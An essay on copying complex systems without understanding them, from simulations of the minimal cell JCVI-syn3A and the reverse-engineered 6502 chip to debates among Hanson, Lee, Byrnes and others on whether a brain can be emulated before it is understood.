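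The latest model, described in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026), simulates the whole life cycle of JCVI-syn3A in three dimensions, from the copying of its DNA to its division. Simulating 105 minutes of the cell's life takes six days of computing. In repeated runs, the cycle took, on average, within two minutes of the real time (Yates, 2026, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*). This is impressive, but the researchers kept testing the model against experiments and refining it, so the result was not a pure prediction. They also used microscope images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows.

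They had to put something in place of the explanations they lacked. ScienceBlog reports that the model pushes the two daughter chromosomes apart with an artificial force, because nobody knows how the real cell separates them. Particle News, a news aggregator, says that the model treats the products of unknown genes as inert spheres. If that is right, proteins that the living cell needs only take up space in the simulated one. A follow-up from May 2026, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, proposes a natural mechanism for separating the chromosomes. The paper bases its DNA replication speed on measurements from a different species of *Mycoplasma*.

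Filling a gap in this way can also decide the result in advance. In JCVI-syn3A the DNA spreads through the whole cell, and two recent models reproduced this. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* argues that the DNA in both models had to spread out, because they placed the ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) where experiments had found them and then fitted the DNA into the remaining space. Both models also left out most of the cell's proteins and the electric charges on them, which may be why the DNA spreads in the real cell.

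The living copy needed none of these rules because its makers built it in the same medium as the original. The laws of physics act on a copied gene just as they did on the original, whether or not anyone understands it. When the medium changes, people have to work out all the relevant effects and write them down. In return, they can look at any part of a simulated cell at any moment. Zan Luthey-Schulten, the chemist who led the modelling, told Yates that the simulations can give the results of hundreds of experiments at once.

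Even in the right medium, builders still need a working original to copy. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota presented SpudCell, a cell assembled from non-living chemicals. It can grow, copy its genome and divide, according to Henderson (2026), in *This synthetic cell is a 'meaningful' step towards building life from scratch*. But Guenot (2026), in *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab*, reports that experts say it is not "truly autonomous". Ten years earlier, JCVI-syn3.0 could already live on its own in a rich broth because its makers had started from a living cell and kept the genes it needed, including the ones they couldn't explain.

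### Five conditions for copying a whole

These cases suggest that people can copy a whole system without a theory of it if:

1. they can identify the parts;
2. they understand what each part does, or reuse it in the same medium;
3. they capture all the interactions that matter;
4. they can test the copy against the original;
5. small errors do not ruin the whole.

Three successes cannot prove that the list is complete. The bomber is the weakest evidence of the three, because the people who copied it could rely on a theory of flight if they needed to.

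Identifying the parts can be difficult even when engineers can inspect the original. Only one of the captured B-29s had de-icing boots, the inflatable rubber strips that break ice off a wing. An engineer who saw only the others would not have known to include them.

To replace a part with something different, a copier has to know what the part does for the rest of the system. Tupolev knew this about an engine, but nobody knew enough about the 79 least understood genes to design a substitute for one. The only option was to reuse the gene itself. Anyone moving a system onto a computer, as in whole brain emulation, can't reuse the original parts.

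Examining parts one at a time makes it easy to miss interactions. A cell may survive the loss of either of two genes but die if it loses both, for instance because each can do the other's job. The designers of JCVI-syn3.0 had to watch for such pairs rather than simply delete every gene that had proved dispensable on its own. Interactions were easier to find in the 6502, because its transistors affect one another mainly through wires visible in a photograph, whereas a molecule in a cell can affect anything it bumps into.

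Tests can reveal a missing part or interaction only if they depend on it. In Jonas and Kording's experiment, 45 percent of the chip's transistors could each be stuck on, one at a time, and all three games would still start. A copy of the chip with one of those faults would have passed the same test.

The experiment also suggests how much damage the chip can take. If ten transistors chosen at random were stuck on, and their effects were independent, the chance that all three games would still start would be 0.45 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 3,000. The wiring therefore had to be almost perfect, which was feasible with a few thousand transistors that all obey the same rule. Slight inaccuracies matter much less than missing or broken parts, because the chip reads every voltage as either high or low. The bomber's skin could likewise be a little too thin in places because the structure had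 strength to spare. A copier who cannot avoid errors should therefore find out whether the system absorbs them, as these two do, or lets them build up as it runs.

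## Why might a brain be copied before it is understood?

Moving a brain onto a computer would require replacing each of its parts with a description of what the part does. People who expect this to work usually argue that the parts are much easier to understand than the whole. The idea is decades old, and Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for it.

### From a robot surgeon to an Oxford workshop

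In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain one layer at a time. As *Pattern Identity* recounts, the surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain's surface to scan the first few millimetres. A computer models the cells in that layer, and the patient, who is awake, can press a button to compare the model with the real tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. The procedure requires no theory of thought. But in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec called direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow" because examining a working brain is tedious, and he expected robotics to make faster progress toward an intelligent machine.

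Sandberg and Bostrom credit the computer scientist Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis of brain emulation, in 1989. Merkle predicted that a complete map of the connections between a human brain's cells was "only a few decades away", but nearly four decades later nobody has made one.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if designing intelligence from scratch proved so hard that copying a brain came first. He imagined that researchers would identify small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and find a "good enough" model of how each unit changes as it interacts with others. They would then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run all the models together. He compared this to moving a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program "if one understands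 the language it was written in".

Hanson thought that such models should exist because physics is local and small disturbances don't disrupt a brain's state, though he admitted they might be hard to find. He also expected failures along the way, and thought that a copy that got something important wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Contrary to his scenario, AI has so far advanced much faster than brain emulation, but that has no bearing on whether the copying would work.

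Hanson and Merkle both took part in the workshop in Oxford in May 2007 that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Its eleven levels of detail are:

| Level | Name | What the model includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in traditional AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
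| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are |
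| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A modeller can make up for a lack of understanding with computing power. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but a brain has far too many molecules to simulate. A level 1 model would run easily, but writing it would require knowing what each part of the brain computes, which is most of a theory of the mind.

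In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models. Another two suspected the first emulations would need level 8 or 9, until people learned what they could leave out. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene expects a mixture of levels. He thinks the timing of spikes will often be enough, and cites Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, a device meant to replace part of the brain's memory system. These are informed guesses, mostly by people who already took brain emulation seriously.

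Sandberg and Bostrom's key assumption, which they call "non-organicism", is that understanding the parts and their interactions is enough. They also assume that the brain has *scale separation*, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at much smaller scales. For example, a physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep affecting large ones.

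If fine details affect the brain's overall behavior at every practical level, as they do in a turbulent fluid, then whole brain emulation won't work. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing this by emulating small pieces of brain at various levels of detail and checking which emulations behave like the originals.

### Hanson's argument from signal processing

Hanson offers a reason to expect scale separation in brains. He gives it in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and again in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The argument goes roughly like this:

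1. Brains evolved to process signals, which means maintaining a particular relation between their inputs and their outputs.
2. Every physical signal processor has far more variables than signals. To work reliably, it must isolate the variables that carry signals from all the others.
3. The signal processing in a brain is the work of its cells, so each type of cell should have a fairly simple description in terms of the signals it receives, stores and sends.
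4. What the whole brain does with signals is the sum of what its cells do with them. Good models of every cell type, plus a scan of a particular brain, are therefore enough to reproduce what that brain does.

The isolation in the second premise is called *decoupling*. A transistor in the 6502 chip contains trillions of jiggling atoms, but the rest of the chip responds only to whether a voltage is high or low. If it also responded to vibrations in the circuit board, the chip would give wrong answers whenever someone bumped the table. An animal would have similar trouble if the shapes it saw changed whenever its pulse quickened. Hanson adds in *The Age of Em* that most brain signals seem to be spikes, which are especially easy to tell apart from everything else going on in a cell. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, quotes the passage in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading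 without reverse engineering*.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks the first premise is empty because it would be true of any object, not just brains. Writing for Econlib (2012), he reports that Hanson has admitted to him several times that he counts everything as a signal processor. Even a rock would qualify, since it "processes" signals about the energy of other objects by warming or cooling.

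Hanson's 2011 post defines "signal processor" narrowly and explicitly excludes the weather. Caplan would be right if the definition were as broad as he takes it to be. Lawrence D'Anna, a commenter on Caplan's post, replied that rocks "do not have high input impedance and low output impedance". A device with these properties, such as a good amplifier, barely disturbs the device that feeds it and is barely disturbed by the device it feeds, so signals run in one direction. Most objects don't work this way. But under such a specific definition, it is no longer obvious that brain cells are signal processors, and Hanson needs evidence that they are.

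Hanson's main example is the artificial ear, or cochlear implant, which about 200,000 people had at the time. A microphone picks up sound, a small computer divides it into bands of pitch, and up to about two dozen electrodes pass the strength of each band to the hearing nerve. The implant does not simulate the fluid, membranes and thousands of sensory cells of a natural ear. Users can often follow speech, though music often sounds poor, and Hanson accepts that someone with one real ear could probably tell the difference.

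Lee points out in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that nobody made hearing implants by scanning an ear. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they designed the implant from their knowledge of what an ear is for. The implant is therefore a poor example of copying without system-level understanding. It does support the second premise, because it shows how few of the ear's physical variables the brain needs. However, the implant is connected to an intact brain, which can learn over months to interpret the new signal. An emulation in which every cell was slightly wrong would have no intact brain to compensate for the errors.

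Hanson's other evidence is that brains keep working after a knock on the head or on drugs. Some drugs interfere with neurotransmitters, yet people who have taken moderate amounts can still do most of what most jobs require. He thinks an emulation equivalent to a person on mild drugs would be good enough, because he is mainly interested in whether emulations could replace human workers.

But a tenth of a milligram of LSD can alter a person's experience for most of a day, and an anaesthetic can switch it off. So the brain tolerates some chemical changes and is extremely sensitive to others, and a modeller has to find out which are which. A brain exposed to a mild drug also has working mechanisms for returning to normal, which a modeller might also get wrong.

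Another commenter on Caplan's post, Stephen Diamond, doubted that evolution would separate signals from everything else as cleanly as an engineer would. Evolution makes small changes to what already exists, so it can't reach most possible designs. An experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex in the 1990s suggests that Diamond's doubt was reasonable. Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a programmable chip to tell a high tone from a low one, testing each candidate on the physical chip. The winning circuit depended on a few components with no wired connection to its output, apparently through stray electrical effects. But that circuit only had to work on one part of one chip, whereas brains have to work through fever, exercise and growth, so natural selection has probably isolated their signals better.

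Even perfect isolation would only mean that a short list of relevant variables exists, and someone would still have to find out what is on it. Hanson is confident that the list is vastly shorter than a list of all the brain's physical variables, but says nobody knows how long it is.

### Specifications and proteins

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee argues that people can emulate computers only because other people designed them to a specification, which records the details that matter so the emulator's programmer can ignore the rest. The brain has no such specification, so in Lee's view a modeller has to guess which details to include and will always leave out some that affect the result. Hanson replied that evolution had designed the brain too, by selecting it for particular functions over millions of years.

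A computer chip is easy to emulate because its signals are so well isolated from everything else in it. A specification helps but isn't essential. The Visual6502 team worked from photographs of the chip, and the developers of Super Nintendo emulators spent years working out timing for themselves. If the brain has a similar division between what matters and what doesn't, researchers can look for it by experiment, though this will take much longer than reading a manual.

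In his second post, Lee discussed protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on a particular shape. In 2011, biologists could read a protein's sequence and understood the chemistry fairly well, but they couldn't compute the shapes of most proteins. Lee noted that the general problem is thought to be NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method can solve all cases in a reasonable time as the chains get longer. He thought computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes", and that a brain might be equally hard to compute even if scientists understood all its neurons. Hanson answered that proteins, like the weather, do not process signals, so he had no reason to expect them to have a simple description.

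Lee's prediction failed within ten years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for around 200 million proteins. One of Lee's readers had already objected that NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and may reveal little about typical ones. Another added that nature doesn't solve the hardest cases either in folding a protein.

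AlphaFold doesn't support Hanson's argument much, though, because it predicts a protein's shape without simulating the forces that fold the chain. DeepMind trained a neural network on more than 100,000 known structures and the sequences of related proteins, so AlphaFold is an example of behaviour copying. Lee was wrong to think that the shapes would remain out of reach, but right that knowing the parts and the rules had not been enough to compute them. Researchers could not easily do the same for brains, since they don't have 100,000 brain scans paired with records of what each brain did.

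Protein folding is also a misleading guide to how much computing a brain would need. To find a protein's shape from the chemistry alone, a program has to search through an astronomical number of possible shapes. To run a model of a brain, it applies the same rules to every cell again and again, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells and connections. At the more detailed levels, this could still take far too much computing. Finding the right settings for the model might, however, require a search.

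### Do small errors snowball?

Lee's remaining objection is that any model of a neuron will be slightly wrong, and that the errors will snowball "in precisely the same way" as in weather forecasts. Dan, a commenter on Lee's first post, explained that forecasts go wrong mainly because the atmosphere is chaotic and magnifies tiny differences. Forecasters run their model from several slightly different starting points, and if it snows in three runs out of ten, they announce a 30 percent chance of snow. But the same models reproduce the climate well, including how warm summers are and how often it snows. Dan concluded that a model could likewise behave as a brain does, even if it couldn't predict what a particular brain would do next.

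Some evidence suggests that brains are chaotic in this way. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the cells it connects to, so a tiny disturbance soon changes the exact pattern of spikes. Rats function despite this, and the researchers concluded that this part of the brain must rely mainly on average firing rates, not on the exact timing of spikes. However, Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision, so small disturbances do sometimes affect behaviour.

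An error in a model's rules is more serious than an error in its starting point. A climate model that forms clouds too easily will have the wrong climate however long it runs. Whether such errors cancel out depends largely on whether they are independent or shared.

Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, about as many as a large cell in the cortex might receive, and the modeller gets the strength of each one wrong by about 10 percent. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too strong and others too weak, and most of the error will cancel. The typical error in the total is

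10% ÷ √10,000 = 0.1%

If the modeller measures the inputs much more accurately but makes every one of them 1 percent too strong, the errors don't cancel, and the total is 1 percent too high. The error in the total is ten times larger than it was when the errors were not shared, even though the error in each input is a tenth the size.

Real neurons also have inhibitory inputs, which make errors larger relative to the net input. If 5,100 inputs excite the cell and 4,900 inhibit it, the net input is only 200 units. Independent errors of 10 percent in each input then typically change the net input by 10 units, or 5 percent. If the excitatory inputs are all 1 percent too strong and the inhibitory inputs are accurate, the error is 51 units, and the net input is 25.5 percent too high.

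Blurry images of individual synapses might cause independent errors, while a stain that makes all synapses look bigger, or a wrong model of a cell type, might cause shared ones. Hanson's plan is particularly vulnerable to shared errors because it uses the same model for every cell of a given type. A model that is slightly too excitable would make millions of cells too excitable.

These sums cover a single step, but in a brain signals travel in loops, and an error can come back as part of the next input. If each trip around the loop multiplies the error e by a factor a, known as the gain, then

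e(t+1) = a × e(t)

With a gain of 1.1, an initial error of 1 percent grows to 100 percent in about 48 trips. An error of 0.1 percent takes about 72, so even the tiny error left over from independent mistakes eventually becomes large. With a gain of 0.9, an initial error dies away, but if the model adds a new error of 1 percent in the same direction on every trip, the total levels off near 10 percent.

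Some loops in the brain seem to have gains very close to 1. When you look to one side, cells in the brainstem keep firing to hold your eyes in place, and the usual explanation is that they keep one another active. In a simple model, this activity would fade in about a tenth of a second without feedback, but it lasts about 20 seconds with a feedback gain of 0.995. If the copied connections are 1 percent too weak, the activity lasts less than 7 seconds. If they are 1 percent too strong, the gain exceeds 1 and the activity grows until something stops it. A living animal can adjust the loop when its eyes drift, so a copy needs either a working version of that adjustment or connections that are accurate to much better than 1 percent.

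Another commenter on Lee's post, TJ Parker, was therefore right to object that not all errors snowball. Engineers routinely accept small errors in their simulations, and many of a copied brain's errors would cancel or fade. But Hanson can't rely on this when every cell of a type shares the same error, or when loops amplify errors. A copy could diverge from its original within seconds and still behave like a normal person, or match it closely at first and then have a seizure.

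### What the copier still has to understand

Lee complained that Hanson had changed his position. On the podcast Hanson had seemed to say that engineers could simply scan a brain and move it to a computer, but now he wanted them to identify the brain's signals and work out what each part does with them. Lee took this as an admission that engineers would need to understand the brain "in some detail".

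Hanson replied in an update to his post that researchers need only "decent models of each cell type as a signal processor". He wrote that some cell types already had good models and researchers just had to build them for the rest. This is consistent with what he had written in 1994. The two men disagreed partly because Lee counted knowledge of how cells process signals as understanding the brain and Hanson did not. If Hanson's argument works, copying a brain still requires understanding how its cells process signals, but not how the brain works as a whole.

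Understanding the brain's parts could still be an enormous amount of work. Hanson told Horgan that the necessary computers, scans and cell models would probably be available within about a century, but in the passage from *The Age of Em* he says only that people will understand the cells "within a millennium at the most". In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes argues that there may be about as many kinds of part to understand as there are mechanisms built from them. He cites cases such as neurons that respond to what happened hours earlier. If he is right, skipping the theory of the whole may not save much work.

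## What must be understood before a brain can be copied?

If Hanson is right, the one large job for brain copiers is to learn how each type of cell processes signals. Steven Byrnes thinks they would also have to work out what the brain's circuits are for. He argues this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), where he treats Hanson as a spokesman for the opposite view.

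### Byrnes's two routes

Byrnes imagines two programs that could come from copying a brain. One, made without reverse engineering, lists each neuron's properties and its connections to other neurons, and nobody can say what any entry is for. The other, made after reverse engineering, resembles a complicated machine-learning project, with variable names such as "value function" and "immune system status vector". People can read its learning rules, but not the scanned numbers that hold one person's memories and habits.

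Both routes start with a map of a human brain's connections, which Byrnes expects to be the slow and expensive part. On the first route, researchers then measure neurons in the laboratory until they can predict each kind's output, and then they run the simulation. On the second, they work out how the brain works, and if they discover that the scan missed something essential, they go back and measure it. For safety reasons, Byrnes would prefer the first route to succeed, but his eight examples make him doubt that it will. He takes most of them from other people's research and admits that he doesn't know all of it well.

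His first example concerns breastfeeding. While a mother is nursing, a group of neurons in her hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, fire together in a short burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the breast release milk. Physiologists could not explain how the cells fired together, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. The cells turned out to release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as a neuron's inputs, and these chemicals spread through the tissue to neighbouring cells. In 2008, Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem for decades, published a computer model that reproduced the bursts.

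A wiring map would show these cells as unconnected, so a model that relied on it would not make them fire together. Yet someone who starts from the behaviour can describe it simply: the cells release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling. Byrnes adds that the neurons in Leng's field were unusually easy to study, and that the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. Someone copying a whole brain without a theory would lack that knowledge for most of its circuits.

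A neuron's response can also depend on what happened hours earlier. An animal that tastes something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found two chemical changes that begin in certain neurons 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One reverses after about three hours and the other after about eight, which presumably lets the brain connect the taste with the later nausea. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would see the same cell respond differently to the same input and not know why.

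Byrnes suspects that some of the brain's slow processes matter more than others. Few people would mind if a copied brain never developed a dislike of oysters. But people seem to find it easier to use an idea they were thinking about three hours ago than one they last considered yesterday, and a copy without this ability might be a poor scientist.

Byrnes also mentions the *synaptic triad*, a junction in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. An ordinary synapse joins two neurons, but a triad joins three, and one of them sends its signal out through a dendrite. He came across this case by chance and expects the brain to have many other parts that are just as odd.

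The example with the widest reach is the *metabotropic* receptor. When a neurotransmitter binds to the other main type, an *ionotropic* receptor, charged particles immediately flow into or out of the cell, which is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor instead sets off a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, and the effects vary enormously. The chain may change how the cell's synapses learn, which genes the cell uses or how much of a signalling chemical it makes, either at once or much later. Byrnes thinks anyone copying a brain would have to trace these chains by experiment in every kind of neuron that has such receptors.

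The other four examples are small circuits that scientists have mapped but can't fully explain, the failure to reproduce all of a worm's behaviour, neurons that may store information by changing the activity of their genes, and astrocytes. Astrocytes are support cells, and in one part of the brain their gene activity follows a daily rhythm that influences when the animal moves about. Byrnes accepts the usual view that people learn mainly through changes at synapses, but he doubts that genes contribute little enough to be left out.

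### How many kinds of part are there?

To compare the two routes, Byrnes calls the number of different low-level parts N and the number of different functional circuits M. Copying without a theory saves a lot of work if N is much smaller than M. The people who copied the 6502 chip, for example, had to understand two types of transistor but not the adders, registers and decoders built from them. Byrnes argues that in the brain N may be about as large as M, because the parts are so varied. He puts M at a few thousand at most, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must also specify the rest of the body.

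That limit applies to N as well, because the same genes specify the cell types, so it does not show which number is larger. A 2023 survey of gene activity sorted the cells of the human brain into more than 3,000 types, which suggests that N is large. But many of those types may process signals in nearly the same way, and a copier could treat them as one. Even if the two numbers were equal, the amount of work might differ. Byrnes finds it fairly easy to come up with explanations of what a circuit is for, but he says most people find it harder, and he leaves readers to decide whether he is good at it or deluded.

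Byrnes also argues that, whatever the numbers, a faulty simulation is hard to fix without understanding the brain. If a simulated brain doesn't behave like a real one, the modeller may have left out gene activity, misjudged a receptor or lost some connections, and can't tell which from the behaviour. Until the simulation works, Byrnes writes, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". If researchers understood what gene activity does in that part of the brain, they could estimate the effect of leaving it out and perhaps find a substitute. Even when the simulation seems to work, someone who doesn't know what a part is supposed to do can't easily judge whether the match is close enough.

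### Many models fit the same measurements

A model may also fit all the available measurements and still be wrong, because the same measurements can fit several models that would behave differently. This problem is called *underdetermination*, and it can arise even with a single neuron.

Imagine a neuron that receives a steady input I from outside and also excites itself through a synapse of strength w. Its gain, g, is the amount of extra firing that each unit of feedback produces. Its firing rate r is then the outside input plus the feedback:

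r = I + g × w × r

Solving for r gives the steady rate:

r = I/(1 − g × w)

Suppose a neuron receives input I and also excites itself through a connection whose strength, w, is 1 according to a scan. The neuron's gain, g, depends on its ion channels, which the scan does not show. If g is 0.5, the neuron fires at a rate of 2I, and if g is 0.9, it fires at 10I. If g is above 1, its activity keeps growing. The same wiring map is therefore consistent with low activity, high activity or uncontrolled activity like that in a seizure.

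Here, a recording would be enough to determine the gain. If the cell fires at 10I, g × w must be 0.9, and since the scan shows that w is 1, g is 0.9. Without the scan, the recording would give only the product, which could come from a synapse of strength 1 with a gain of 0.9 or a synapse of strength 0.5 with a gain of 1.8. These two cells fire at the same rate, but if a drug adds 0.05 to the gain of each, the first cell's rate rises to 20I and the second's to only about 13I.

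Real brains have far more unknowns. Litwin-Kumar and Turaga (2019) point out in *Constraining computational models using electron microscopy wiring diagrams* that if a connectome covers only part of a circuit, the missing neurons make it harder still to infer an accurate model. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, call realistic models of spiking networks "necessarily underconstrained", even with the best available data on connections. They conclude that modellers have to explore the whole range of values that the data permit.

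A cluster of about thirty neurons, the *stomatogastric ganglion*, drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach. According to a passage from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, which Byrnes quotes but says he hasn't checked, the circuit's wiring is known, but decades of work have not fully explained how it functions. Also according to the passage, the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals.

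Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated one of this circuit's rhythms, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. They used one model neuron for each group and connected the three with seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions, and each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to nearly fix the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

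In about 20 percent of the circuits, the bursts came in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They found that 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, fell within the range of the real animals on every measure. These successful circuits had little else in common. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh was nearly always weak. The paper shows two circuits that have very similar rhythms, even though every strength it compares differs between them by at least a factor of three.

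Circuits with the same synapses could also behave differently. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses but different versions of the neurons. One produced the proper rhythm, one produced the bursts in the wrong order, and in another only one of the three cells fired. Knowing the exact strength of every synapse would therefore not have been enough to ensure that a copy behaved like the original.

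*Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes a similar result in a model of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain that helps keep similar memories apart. Of 47 model networks that met the modellers' criteria, four had similar activity and separated patterns about equally well, but their connections were very different. In one, a whole class of neurons never fired.

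These are simplified models, and *Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, questions whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real lobsters vary. That criticism matters less to someone copying a brain than to a biologist, because even if all lobsters were identical inside, a copier with incomplete measurements would still have to choose among the models that fit the data. Prinz and colleagues suggest a way to narrow the choice. A real circuit has to keep working when neuromodulators change the properties of its cells, and some of the 452,516 circuits might not.

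Their results are partly good news, because they suggest that a copier doesn't need to get every value exactly right as long as the values work together. But values taken from different animals may not. Suppose one animal has the first of the two cells described above (w = 1, g = 0.9) and another has the second (w = 0.5, g = 1.8). Both cells are stable, but a modeller who averaged them would get a synapse strength of 0.75 and a gain of 1.35. The product of these is slightly more than 1, so the modelled cell would be unstable and its activity would keep growing.

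### How much can a few recordings settle?

Nobody can record from every neuron in a large brain, so it matters how much a sample can reveal about the rest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, investigated this with pairs of simulated networks. One network, the teacher, stood in for a real brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as their gains. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from a larval circuit that controls movement and the other from the adult circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

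With only a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the rest well above chance. Students without the wiring map failed. The number of recordings the student needed depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe what the whole network is doing. For example, a circuit that tracks direction mainly has to represent one angle, so a few well-chosen cells can reveal a lot about the others. Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons to record first.

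This is encouraging for copiers, because it suggests that a map and a modest set of recordings can together do what neither can do alone. But a working copy would have to do better than "well above chance", and nobody knows the dimensionality of everything a human brain does. The student was also built with the same kind of equation that the teacher's neurons obeyed. If a real circuit relies on something the model lacks, such as oxytocin from dendrites, fitting may compensate with the wrong gains, producing a model that matches the recordings but goes wrong in new conditions.

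Modellers who know what a circuit does can also use that knowledge to fill in unknown values. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) took the wiring of the fly's motion pathways from a connectome and found the missing values by training the model to detect motion. This is closer to Byrnes's second route than his first, because the modellers had to know what the circuit was for.

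### Which properties are relevant?

Sandberg and Bostrom want an emulation to include all the "relevant properties" of the brain. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks which properties those are. Calling a property relevant means claiming that some aspect of the mind depends on it, so anyone who lists the relevant properties already has part of a theory of the mind.

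Mandelbaum mainly attacks the idea that a wiring map is enough. The map leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, yet drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the map. That idea is rather easy to attack, because most people at the Oxford workshop expected to need much more than a wiring map. His better point is that the finer the relevant details are, the more a copier has to measure and know, even though copying was supposed to save people from having to understand everything. Mandelbaum thinks the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future if the copy had to be accurate down to each molecule.

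Theories of consciousness disagree about which details matter. The higher-order thought theory says that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. The global workspace theory says that a mental state is conscious when many other processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so on either theory a computer could in principle be conscious. The biological theory, which Ned Block defends, says that consciousness depends on the brain's particular machinery, including how it converts signals between electrical and chemical form. If that is true, a copy on a computer might talk and act like the original but feel nothing. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

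Experiments can show which details affect behaviour, so a copier who cares only about behaviour doesn't have to choose among these theories. Testing which details matter for consciousness is much harder, because an accurate copy would probably claim to be conscious whether or not it was. This is a reason to worry for anyone who hopes to survive as an upload, though perhaps not for someone who only wants the copy to do useful work.

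Mandelbaum accepts that success depends on one's aims, but he doubts that useful work and consciousness are easy to separate, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. A copy that felt nothing might therefore want nothing and do nothing. This seems to go too far, since a model that reproduced all the effects of hunger on a person's behaviour would look for food whether or not it felt hungry. A copy without neuromodulators might well lack motivation, but that would be a fault in its mechanism, which researchers could detect without a theory of consciousness.

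### Can a copier manage without the missing knowledge?

Many of the details in Byrnes's list may average out or have little effect on the whole. Even when a receptor sets off a long chain of reactions, the modeller needs only the chain's overall effect on how the cell fires and learns. The lobster simulations also show that a circuit can work with very different settings. But only one circuit in five produced the bursts in the right order. If a brain had ten such circuits with independent random settings, the chance that all ten would get the order right is about one in ten million. Averaging can't help if the model leaves the same mechanism out of every cell in a group, such as the release of oxytocin from dendrites.

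Living neurons have another way of coping with errors. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target. A model that copied the rules for these adjustments might correct some of its own wrong values as it ran. The modeller would have to understand those rules too, but might not have to measure thousands of separate settings.

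Copiers can also hope to find missing parts by testing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that only experiments can show which details are essential, and they recommend starting with the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish. Researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, build a model and see where it goes wrong. This partly answers Byrnes's point about failure, because researchers can compare an emulation's internal parts with the original's. If the model's errors begin in one type of cell, they can examine that type first.

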